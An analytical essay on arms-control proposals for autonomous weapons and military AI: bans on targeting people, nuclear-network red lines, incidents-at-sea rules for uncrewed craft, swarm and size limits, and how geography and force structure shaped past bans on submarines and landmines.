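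Scharre calls the drone operator a critical target, because a remotely piloted drone is useless without one. Each side therefore tries to find and kill the other's operators. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace targeting by humans. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, frames the issue as how a country at war can balance survival and ethics.

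Defenders of the ban can reply that armies would lose less than it first appears. A drone could home in on the signal from an enemy operator's antenna, much as the Harpy homes in on a radar, because the ban allows attacks on objects. Such an attack would still kill the people beside the antenna. Armies can also reduce their need for autonomy by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so a human can choose the target until impact. However, the cable can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

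Machines may eventually replace some soldiers. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack in the autumn of 2026 that used armed ground robots and no infantry. Russian drones defeated the robots. Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. If such attacks became normal, armies would want autonomy mainly to fight other machines, and they would give up less by accepting a ban on targeting people. Infantry still has to hold the ground, so this prospect gives neither army much reason to accept a ban during the present war.

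Whether the ban would work therefore depends on when states agree to it. Two armies already fighting with drones under heavy jamming would probably refuse it or break it. States that have not yet trained their forces around such weapons could accept it more easily. They might keep it for some time if each believed the other was doing so, though this would be hardest in the kind of war that makes people want the ban.

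### Would the ban make other machine killing acceptable?

Many campaigners want human control over all uses of force, and they fear that prohibiting one kind of autonomous weapon would imply that the rest are acceptable. Russell raises this concern about the minimum-size compromise, which he expects would lead governments to accept that large enough machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would then press for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably develop. Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

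A size limit would also allow much of what has already been done with autonomous weapons. If negotiators adopted the 400-gram threshold from 1868 as a minimum payload, the Kargu-2 would be legal, because it carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive. The rule might prevent swarms of tiny drones, but it would still allow larger ones to target infantry.

A ban on all autonomous attacks against people answers Russell's objection better, since it rejects the principle that machines may choose human targets. But it doesn't cover attacks on objects that also kill people. Supporters of the ICRC's approach would therefore combine the ban with rules for all other autonomous attacks. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomes both this structure and the call for new law. Under such a treaty, a drone that attacked radars would be legal only within limits, and nobody could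 read the ban on targeting people as permission for all other attacks.

The combined treaty would be harder to agree on. Rules such as "effective human supervision" bring back the disputes that a bright line is supposed to avoid, and each added rule gives a government another reason to refuse. Scharre would let states pursue his measures separately, so failure on one need not stop the others. That is probably the more realistic route to a ban on targeting people, but it has the drawback that campaigners fear. A treaty containing only that ban would not have covered the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

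## What other narrow limits have been proposed?

An army that relies on drones to kill infantry would give up a lot under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other proposals would restrict attacks on nuclear networks, for example, or the behaviour of uncrewed ships near foreign warships, without affecting that use of drones. Most come from researchers, and some are only a sentence or two that no negotiator has tested.

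### AI attacks on nuclear networks

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Trump in Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented the ideas of an American and a Chinese scholar side by side. Melanie Sisson works at Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in an expert dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The participants do not speak for their governments, but according to Brookings (2025), they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launches, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima.

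AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

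In an earlier exchange from the same dialogue, to which Xiao also contributed, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl suggested that each country promise "not to use AI to interfere with" the other's nuclear command networks. The three wordings differ in practice. Suppose an American officer orders an AI agent to break into the network behind a Chinese early-warning radar and shut it down. Kahl's pledge would forbid this, but Sisson's rule would allow it because a human started the attack. Jiang's red line would forbid it only if an agent that chooses every step after the order counts as attacking "autonomously". None of the three would forbid human hackers from disabling the same radar without AI.

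A ban on all interference with nuclear networks would be simpler, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved. But nuclear networks would still be hard to define. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua pointed out in the same exchange that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on a satellite during a conventional war could therefore cut a nuclear link by accident. Spying can also be hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack, because an intruder who is only copying files may need the same access as one preparing to disable the system.

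Jiang asked for two things that AsiaOne does not attribute to Sisson. One is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Such a definition would bring a general standard back into a narrow agreement, and the experts have not agreed on one themselves. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the dialogue had no agreed glossary and that the American side's terms did not include the phrase. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang also calls for more research on what such control looks like in practice.

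Jiang also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, and Freeman thinks a Chinese response can take days because junior officers must wait for the leadership. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne's report appeared.

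### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Ships of the two navies often followed each other closely, and aircraft from each side flew low over the other's decks. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

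According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance, and aircraft commanders had to use "the greatest caution and prudence". Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit the number or type of either side's weapons. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

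About half of these rules are general standards. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so "safe" stayed undefined. The agreement still seems to have worked. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) described recent close passes by Russian aircraft as rare hiccups in the agreement's 44 years.

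It helped that the conduct was visible. A ship's crew could see and photograph an aircraft diving at them, so nobody had to inspect a weapon to establish what had happened. Sailors on both sides also shared the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and risked their own lives if they ignored them. These shared rules and risks gave "safe distance" a common meaning, which "appropriate human judgement" lacks between rival armies.

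The navies sent complaints through naval attachés, and officers discussed them at annual meetings away from the press. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who saw a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish him. In public, a government would probably have denied the incident. The meetings also let each navy explain an incident before the other treated it as a deliberate breach, so false alarms did less damage.

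The agreement contained no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its other aims, and that the rivalry changed form without easing. But the agreement needed only to prevent collisions and misread manoeuvres, and it could do that while the two navies remained enemies.

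### The same rules without a crew

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They mainly argue that other countries can watch how an uncrewed ship or aircraft behaves even if they cannot read its code. One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous craft never fires unless somebody has fired at it. States could also mark autonomous craft with lights or radio signals, or keep them out of disputed areas.

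Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, and a Russian fighter caused an American Reaper to crash in the Black Sea in 2023. Scharre notes that people controlled both drones remotely and could decide how to respond. An autonomous drone would do whatever its programmers had chosen in advance. Under a shoot-second rule, its programmers would have to define what counts as being fired at. A warning shot, a collision or a sensor fault that looks like an attack might count. Kahl's version avoids this problem by requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, including by AI-enabled craft. But a rival could not see whether a human had authorised a shot, though it could usually tell who fired first.

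Advance notice, attaché channels and annual reviews would all carry over easily to drones. But drones have no sailors aboard whose fear for their own lives encourages caution, so a captain may take more risks with a drone than with a crewed ship, and may also worry less about ramming one. A navy cannot discipline software, but it can correct a fault across its whole fleet, and the other side can watch whether the craft behave differently at the next encounter. Most of these rules would not work for underwater drones, because a rival often cannot see them.

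The United States and China have already tried something similar with crewed forces. They signed agreements on maritime consultation in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS acknowledges that incidents have continued. China objects to some American patrols being near its coast at all, and a rule about how close ships may pass would not settle that objection.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

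Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drones and terrorism, wants the US government to declare that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he defines a swarm as multiple drones that collaborate towards shared objectives. "Fully autonomous" means the drones move and choose targets by themselves.

Kallenborn's argument is partly about scale. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and an army could presumably add more until the swarm could kill thousands. Kallenborn also argues that people cannot direct so many drones, while software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This second reason is hard to reconcile with Russell's warning that swarms could pick out exactly the people their owner wanted to kill. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's reason but strengthen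 Russell's.

Labeling swarms as weapons of mass destruction would make it illegal to place them in orbit or on the seabed, where existing treaties forbid such weapons, but an army could still use one on land. Kallenborn expects the label to encourage export controls, sanctions and new treaties. Great powers have tended to join treaties on weapons of mass destruction. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of ‘WMD’* points out that the United States, Russia and China have all joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whereas none of them has joined the landmine ban.

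The proposal lacks a threshold. Two drones that hunt a tank together meet Kallenborn's definition, but few governments would call them weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn would treat an attack by 10,000 drones on civilians very differently from one by two drones on a military base, and concedes that an exact threshold is probably impossible. If negotiators set the threshold at 1,000 drones, an army could launch two swarms of 999 and say they were separate. Schelling's objection to allowing ten nuclear weapons applies here.

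Major powers might not lose much by giving up swarm attacks on cities. In the full study, Kallenborn concludes that swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably be a poor strategic deterrent. Kallenborn also finds that swarms could help keep enemy forces out of an area, the use that navies and air forces would want to exempt.

### A minimum size

Russell's group discussed a compromise in Boston in 2019 that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which are at least quantities that anyone can measure. Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that this might suit the strongest states because they could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and so would not have to fear that a rival would surprise them with one.

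Suppose the rule required each drone to carry at least 400 grams of explosive, the figure from the 1868 declaration on exploding projectiles, and each drone took up four litres when folded. A forty-foot container would then hold about 17,000 of them, compared with the million in Russell's scenario. An attacker could still kill thousands of people, but would need far more containers, explosive and money to kill a million.

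The 1868 declaration also shows how compliance with a numerical limit can erode. Russell says the limit has held "at least approximately". Armies have mostly avoided rifle bullets that explode inside people, but fighter aircraft in the Second World War fired explosive shells weighing about a third of the declaration's minimum weight. Governments had set that minimum with infantry in mind and did not feel bound by it when they wanted to shoot down aircraft.

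Inspectors could quickly weigh a captured drone, but they would still have to show that it was autonomous. Russell told Breaking Defense that no spy agency could stop people from making small numbers of killer drones. A treaty could prevent open mass production, perhaps with inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons. Russell was arguing for a full ban, but the same inspections could support a size limit.

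States also share an interest in keeping such drones from terrorists. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) suggests controls on bulk purchases of civilian products that could become weapons, like the limits on how much uranium a person may own. The analogy is weak, since small drones use motors, cameras and chips that shops sell all over the world. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, proposes non-proliferation as an alternative to a ban, because major powers will not give up technology that matters to their forces.

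### Recall and automatic shutdown

The last proposed limit would require that people be able to recall any autonomous system, or that the system shut itself down. It appears mostly as one item in broader texts. The Pentagon's AI principles, which CNAS reprints, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. The ICRC's proposed rules and China's 2022 paper also include versions of this requirement.

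Recall and shutdown work differently. Recall needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and armies want autonomy largely because of jamming. Jamming would defeat a drone that had to turn back whenever it lost contact, but nobody could recall a drone that was allowed to carry on without contact. Hackers could also imitate a recall signal.

A timer can disable a weapon without a communications link. States have agreed to similar rules before, with figures that engineers can test a weapon against. A 1907 convention on sea mines allowed navies to lay drifting mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Under a 1996 protocol to the CCW, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

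The right time limit would depend on the weapon. A small drone's battery runs out within an hour anyway, so a one-hour limit would not restrict it. The same limit would take away most of the value of an underwater drone that waits for months. A time limit would mainly stop weapons from fighting on after a ceasefire or after their owners had lost track of them, but it would not prevent a mistake in the first minute.

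### The proposals against the five tests

The table also includes the nuclear-decision line and the ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

| Proposal | Conspicuous | Definable | Observable | Tolerable cost | Hard to erode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decides on nuclear use | Yes, it has no exceptions | Mostly, though automatic retaliation is unclear | No, launch software is secret | Yes, leaders want to keep this power | Partly, AI can take over warning and advice |
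| No autonomous weapon targets people | Yes, people differ from objects | Partly, trucks and motorcycles are hard cases | Poorly, the target list is in software | Not for armies fighting under heavy jamming | Poorly, engineers can relabel targets |
| No AI interference with nuclear networks | Fairly, nuclear weapons already stand apart | Poorly, conventional forces share the links | Poorly, intruders hide and AI leaves little trace | Disputed, war plans may include such attacks | Partly, spying shades into sabotage |
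| Autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction | Partly, the category is famous but swarms are a new member | Poorly, no number is natural | Partly, observers can count drones but not see autonomy | Partly, forces want swarms against military targets | Poorly, swarms can grow or split |
| Conduct rules for uncrewed craft | Partly, navies know the model but it has many rules | Fairly, seafaring practice fills the gaps | Yes on the surface and in the air, no under water | Yes, nobody gives up a weapon | Fairly, annual reviews can catch small changes |
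| Minimum size or payload | Poorly, only the 1868 figure stands out | Yes, inspectors can weigh a drone | Partly, weight does not reveal autonomy | Yes for major powers, less so for poorer armies | Poorly, makers will press for a lower number |
| Recall or automatic shutdown | Partly, an off switch is familiar but a time limit is arbitrary | A timer yes, recall under jamming no | Poorly, unless a weapon outlasts its limit | A timer often, recall seldom | Poorly, a limit of hours can become days |

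The conduct rules do best overall, although they are further from a single bright line than any other proposal in the table. Their advantage is that they restrict what craft do in view of the other side. They also require the least of states, and would not stop any army from using autonomous weapons in a war.

Experts would dispute several of these judgements. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that such an agreement would have a downside for Washington, because it would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as the equal of the American and Soviet fleets. That objection is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. Sun, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), would extend the requirement for human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems,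 but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks AI may bring benefits there.

The sharpest disagreement is over small drones. Scharre told Breaking Defense that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew, while Russell wanted a treaty to prevent mass production from starting. Choussat (2026) sees few remaining barriers to the mass deployment of drones meant to kill civilians, and stresses the limits of defences against them. States have less reason to negotiate over swarms or minimum sizes if Scharre is right, but more reason, and little time to do so, if Choussat is.

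## How do force structure and geography shape the bans a state accepts?

A minimum size for autonomous weapons would hardly affect a navy that wants robot submarines, but it would take cheap drones away from an army that can afford little else. Most limits burden some states more than others, depending on a state's terrain, its supply of soldiers, how far from home it expects to fight, what its factories can make and which weapons it already owns.

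Governments bargain with these differences in mind. In 1926 and 1927, delegates preparing a League of Nations disarmament conference could not agree whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, the weight that aircraft could lift, or the number of personnel. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021), Christopher Ford, who had recently been the most senior US official for arms control, writes that each method had supporters who promoted whichever one favoured their own air service or harmed it least. A state that proposes a ban likewise tends to choose a weapon that its rival needs more than it does.

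### An equal ban at unequal prices

Scharre and Lamberth describe a state's interest in arms control as a balance between wanting to keep a weapon and wanting to stop its enemies from using it. A hypothetical example shows why this balance differs from state to state.

Two rivals, A and B, have the same weapon. In a war between them, A's weapons would benefit A by *a* and harm B by the same amount, while B's would benefit B by *b* and harm A equally. If both give the weapon up, each also gains *s* from lower spending, fewer civilian deaths and a lower risk of escalation.

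A's net gain from the ban = b − a + s

B's net gain from the ban = a − b + s

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 6 and *s* is 1. A gains 5 from the ban and B loses 3, so A will propose it and B will refuse, even though its terms are the same for both. Both sides avoid a loss only if *a* and *b* differ by no more than *s*.

By this reasoning, two rivals could give up even a very powerful weapon if each valued it about equally. In practice they rarely give one up, partly because either might cheat and partly because either might need the weapon against a third state. If that third state has not accepted the ban, a rival that expects to fight it loses an advantage there, while the third state gives up nothing in return.

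### Britain and the submarine, 1921 to 1930

Britain imported much of its food by sea, and in 1917 German submarines nearly cut off the supply. At the Washington naval conference in December 1921, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed abolishing submarines. According to the official account in Papers Past's *Case for Abolition*, Lee said that German submarines had sunk 12 million tons of shipping and drowned more than 20,000 non-combatants, but had not sunk any ship in Britain's main battle fleet. He also argued that submarines were poor at defending coasts, because if they had been good at it, no country would have wanted them more than the British Empire.

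Lee offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine force if the other powers did the same. Britain had about 82,000 tons of submarines built or under construction, more than any power except the United States, but it could rely on its surface fleet for most of what it wanted to do at sea. Abolition would also have removed the greatest danger to its food supply.

France had a weaker surface fleet and distant colonies. Its delegate, Albert Sarraut, called the submarine a defensive weapon and said that large ones were more humane because they could rescue the crews of the ships they sank. The argument was convenient, since France also wanted large submarines to reach its colonies. Italy said it needed submarines to defend its coasts and supply lines, and Japan defended their legitimate use.

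The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that the United States did not support abolishing submarines at that conference either. An American advisory committee thought submarines particularly suited weak naval powers. It added that the United States was short of cruisers and needed a large submarine force to protect its distant possessions.

The powers could not even agree on a ceiling for submarine tonnage. Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage* records an American proposal of 60,000 tons each for Britain and the United States. Papers Past reported at the time that France refused any limit for itself below 90,000 tons, although it had fewer than 43,000 tons built or under construction. The conference then drew up rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships, but according to the Naval Submarine League, these never became binding because France would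 not join.

Britain restated its position at a naval conference in Geneva in 1927 (Hansard 1928) and tried again in London in February 1930. The table follows the Comms Museum's summary of the five delegations' arguments. The numbers include submarines under construction or planned.

| State | Submarines | Position in 1930 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and its empire | 66 | For abolition | Submarines defended coasts poorly and invited attacks on merchant ships |
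| United States | 127 | For abolition | They were expensive and especially easy to abuse |
| France | 99 | Against | They were its only protection against a distant blockade by surface fleets |
| Italy | 67 | Undecided | Abolition would favour the stronger navies |
| Japan | 71 | Against | They were a convenient and adequate means of national defence |

The French navy minister, Georges Leygues, also disputed Britain's claim that submarines were useless against warships. He put Allied warship losses to submarines at 312,000 tons, 191,000 of them British, according to Papers Past's *Submarine Thorny Problem at Naval Conference*. If he was right, Britain had a second reason to want submarines gone, because they threatened the surface fleet its power depended on.

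Italy was the most open about the unequal effects of a ban. According to The Spectator, Italian foreign minister Dino Grandi argued that submarines were necessary only because battleships existed, and he was willing to discuss abolishing both. That would have been more even, since the strongest navies would have lost their strongest ships, but Britain and the United States kept their battleships.

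Britain's fallback was to make submarines so few and so small that they could only defend coasts. This too suited Britain, since small submarines could not easily reach its ocean trade routes. The conference eventually capped the submarine tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy stayed outside the cap. All five accepted rules for attacks on merchant ships, but those rules collapsed soon after war began in 1939.

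### The landmine treaty and Korea

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is the nearest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since the ICRC counts such mines as crude autonomous weapons. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, store or transfer mines that a person sets off.

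President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The official reason, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), was that American forces still needed the mines on the Korean peninsula. North Korea had a very large army just across the border from Seoul, and mines would slow its infantry while reinforcements arrived. In the final negotiations in 1997, American diplomats asked for an exception for Korea. They also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that protected anti-tank mines from soldiers trying to clear them. Other governments refused because an exception for one country's hardest border would have led other countries to seek their own.

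Most of the governments that signed had no such border. They could give up mines without losing much military strength, and in many of their countries civilians were losing legs to mines.

American policy has since moved further from the treaty. President Biden limited the use of these mines in 2022, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy on 2 December 2025. According to Abramson, Hegseth's directive lets the United States deploy mines without geographic restriction and leaves much of the decision to field commanders. Korea alone therefore no longer explains the American position.

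### Five neighbours of Russia leave

Five European members left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, each six months after giving notice. The notification dates in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
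| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa anti-landmine treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), they said that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's foreign ministry cited the country's defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine as reasons for leaving, according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*.

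The five countries' borders had not moved since they joined, but they now thought invasion more likely, which made a weapon that slows an invader more valuable to them. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), from an Estonian defence think tank, cites the war in Ukraine as evidence. Russia's defensive line in southern Ukraine, more than 800 kilometres long and densely mined, played a significant part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The Baltic states are now building their own defensive belt, up to 50 kilometres deep in places, and plan to lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting starts.

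Delval and Rogers also explain the timing. A member cannot leave the treaty while it is fighting a war, so a state that fears invasion has to decide beforehand. The drafters presumably meant this clause to keep the ban in force when armies would most want to break it, but it also gave nervous members a reason to leave early.

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005 and waited too long to withdraw. In July 2025 it declared it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its current situation when it joined. Delval and Rogers think this argument is hard to sustain, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension that December.

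As of late November 2026, 162 countries remained bound by the mine ban treaty, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine is still bound by it, although researchers found that it had used the mines. Russia, which never joined, has used them widely. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to resume producing mines.

### What limits on autonomy would cost today

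The table gives estimates of how much two limits would hinder several states in the war each is fighting or mainly preparing for. The first limit bans autonomous weapons that target people, and the second requires a person to approve every attack. The last column lists what each government has said or done that is most relevant to these limits.

| State and war | Ban on targeting people | Approval of every attack | Related positions |
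|---|---|---|---|
| United States, over Taiwan | Low | High | Outside the landmine treaty; helped block legal rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026 |
| China, over Taiwan | Low at sea, higher after a landing | High | Outside the landmine treaty; would ban the use of a very narrow class of autonomous weapons |
| Russia, in Ukraine | High | High | Outside the landmine treaty; helped block legal rules in November 2026 |
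| Ukraine | Very high | High | Bound by the landmine treaty but declared it suspended |
| South Korea | High | High | Outside the landmine treaty; hosted the REAIM summit of 2024 |
| North Korea | Moderate | Moderate | Outside the landmine treaty; voted against the 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command |
| Israel | Moderate | High | Outside the landmine treaty; attended the 2024 REAIM summit without endorsing its text |
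| Baltic states | High | High | Left the landmine treaty |

To take Taiwan, China would have to carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. The United States would mainly try to sink the ships before the troops landed. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Both sides would presumably jam each other's radios and satellites, so a drone that needed human approval to fire might never receive it.

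This rule would probably constrain the United States more than China. Guam, one of the main American bases in the region, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, so American forces depend on long satellite links. Chinese forces could use cables and shorter radio links from their own coast. This may be one reason Chinese officials endorse human control more readily than American officials do, though China's definition of control also requires very little.

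American officials have long found autonomy easier to defend in the kinds of battle their forces are built for. A State Department paper, *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (Ford, 2020), suggests that lethal autonomy might be appropriate in undersea duels, air battles between major powers and a massed tank battle in the desert. In each, software could look for clearly military targets with few civilians nearby. But Ford did not propose banning autonomy in other settings, and doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons well enough to ban them.

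In Ukraine, the ban on targeting people would probably weaken the defender more. Russia has about four times as many people and attacks largely with infantry, while Ukraine uses drones to hold long stretches of front with few soldiers. If both gave up drones that choose human targets, Russia might gain an advantage. The arithmetic above implies that Russia would propose such a ban, but it has opposed new legal rules of any kind. Perhaps it values its own drones more than this comparison suggests, or expects rules agreed now to restrict it in later wars.

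Korea differs from Ukraine because the location of any front is already known. The demilitarised zone is about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, and almost no civilians live in it. An autonomous gun that fires at people would be less likely to hit a civilian there than almost anywhere else, and South Korea has fewer and fewer young men to guard it. A South Korean company built a sentry gun for the border in the 2000s. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, so a rule requiring human approval of every attack could lead to more deaths unless it exempted defences against rockets and shells.

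South Korea's diplomacy fits these trade-offs fairly well. It helped write a general text on responsible military AI, which left each government to judge the right level of human involvement. But it has stayed out of the landmine treaty, and Landmine Monitor (2025) lists it among the countries that appear to have kept the capacity to make anti-personnel mines. North Korea, with an army of around a million, has less need for machines to replace soldiers. It used anti-personnel mines again in the period covered by ABC News' report, so it values weapons that close off ground.

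Israel's most urgent need is speed against rockets and missiles, some of which arrive within a minute or two of launch. A rule that a person must approve each interception would badly weaken this defense, but a ban on autonomous targeting of people would not affect interceptors. Israel often fights people on foot, but those enemies have seldom been able to jam its drones as Russia and Ukraine jam each other's, so an Israeli operator can usually keep choosing the targets. The ban would hurt Israel more against a better-equipped enemy, or if armed groups acquired powerful jammers.

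Most of these governments would give up very little by accepting a rule that no AI decides on nuclear use. Israel would find it especially hard to commit to the rule publicly, because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. It could hardly publish the kind of policy that the 2025 UN resolution asked for.

Small states short of soldiers have the strongest case for cheap autonomous weapons. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and cannot replace heavy losses. It also cannot afford many large drones, so a minimum-size rule would hurt it more than it would hurt the United States. But a small population matters much less without a hostile neighbour. For example, the Marshall Islands, which has no army, and Tonga both joined the landmine treaty in 2025.

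### Why the ban costs less at sea

At sea, almost everyone a navy wants to attack is inside a ship, an aircraft or a submarine. The proposed ban would allow a weapon that searches for the outline of a destroyer, even though it may kill 300 sailors, just as it would allow an attack on a crewed tank. The ban would affect a navy mainly in unusual cases, such as small boarding parties. The law of war already protects sailors whose ship has sunk, as long as they stop fighting, so a navy would give up no lawful target by agreeing not to attack them.

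On land, soldiers leave their vehicles, dig trenches and walk between positions. They remain lawful targets, and an army that destroys vehicles but cannot attack infantry cannot stop an assault. A ban on targeting people therefore removes a central use of drones in a land war but only a marginal one at sea. It also prevents fewer deaths at sea, because drones there rarely target people.

Civilian cargo ships and fishing boats also crowd the Taiwan Strait, and China trains some fishing crews as a militia. A weapon designed to attack vessels of a certain size could sink a trawler without breaking a ban on targeting people. To protect civilians in a naval war, governments would need further rules about which ships a weapon may attack, and those rules would restrict both navies more than that ban would.

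The advantage would also end if Chinese troops landed in Taiwan, because both the defenders and the invaders would then want drones that could find infantry despite jamming. Taiwan would bear much of the burden of a ban that Washington and Beijing had considered a minor sacrifice, even though it is not a member of the United Nations and would probably not take part in the negotiations.

### Lines that suit two states but not a third

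The United States and China could conceivably accept a ban on AI weapons that target people, because they would expect to fight each other mainly at sea. Poland, which expects any Russian attack to come overland, would find the same ban harder to accept, as would South Korea. The United States would then have to choose between a deal with China and the wishes of allies who want these weapons for themselves or for the American troops beside them.

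China faces a similar problem on its border with India, where soldiers from the two countries have fought hand to hand in the mountains. A ban that did little to weaken China against the American navy might weaken it considerably there, unless India joined too. In deciding whether to join, India would have to consider Pakistan.

Negotiators can reduce this problem by making a promise apply only between the states that give it. The declarations that governments made at The Hague in 1899, on gas, balloons and expanding bullets, worked this way, as Ford notes in his history. The United States and China could promise not to use autonomous weapons against each other's people while keeping them for other wars. But each would know that the other could break the promise more easily, because it still had the weapons and had trained with them. An agreement to destroy the weapons would be more reassuring,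 but both states would have to give up more, since neither could use them against anyone.

A third state can also prevent a deal between two countries that hardly fear each other. In 1927, Britain and the United States failed to agree on limits for cruisers, the medium-sized warships they relied on to protect distant interests. Ford cites the historian Dick Richardson, who found that both governments had set their demands partly with Japan's growing navy in mind. By 1936, according to Ford, the remaining naval agreements bound only powers that no longer feared one another much. Japan had walked out, Italy had refused to sign, and Germany was rearming.

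### What geography does not explain

Explaining a government's position by its geography is easy once the position is known, so comparing countries in similar situations is a better test. Several such countries behaved differently from one another.

Like Britain, Japan was an island empire that depended on imports by sea, yet it opposed abolishing submarines in 1921 and again in 1930. American submarines later sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost in the Second World War. Japanese leaders had thought of submarines mainly as a way to weaken an approaching American fleet, and they seem to have underestimated how much harm enemy submarines could do to Japan.

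The United States also misjudged the submarine's value. Its coastline and possessions were much the same in 1930 as in 1921, but it went from opposing a ban on submarines to supporting one, at a time when it had more of them than any other country. Its official reasons in 1930 were the expense of submarines and the memory of German attacks on merchant ships, which had drawn it into the First World War. If the other powers had agreed, it would have given up one of its most effective weapons against Japan.

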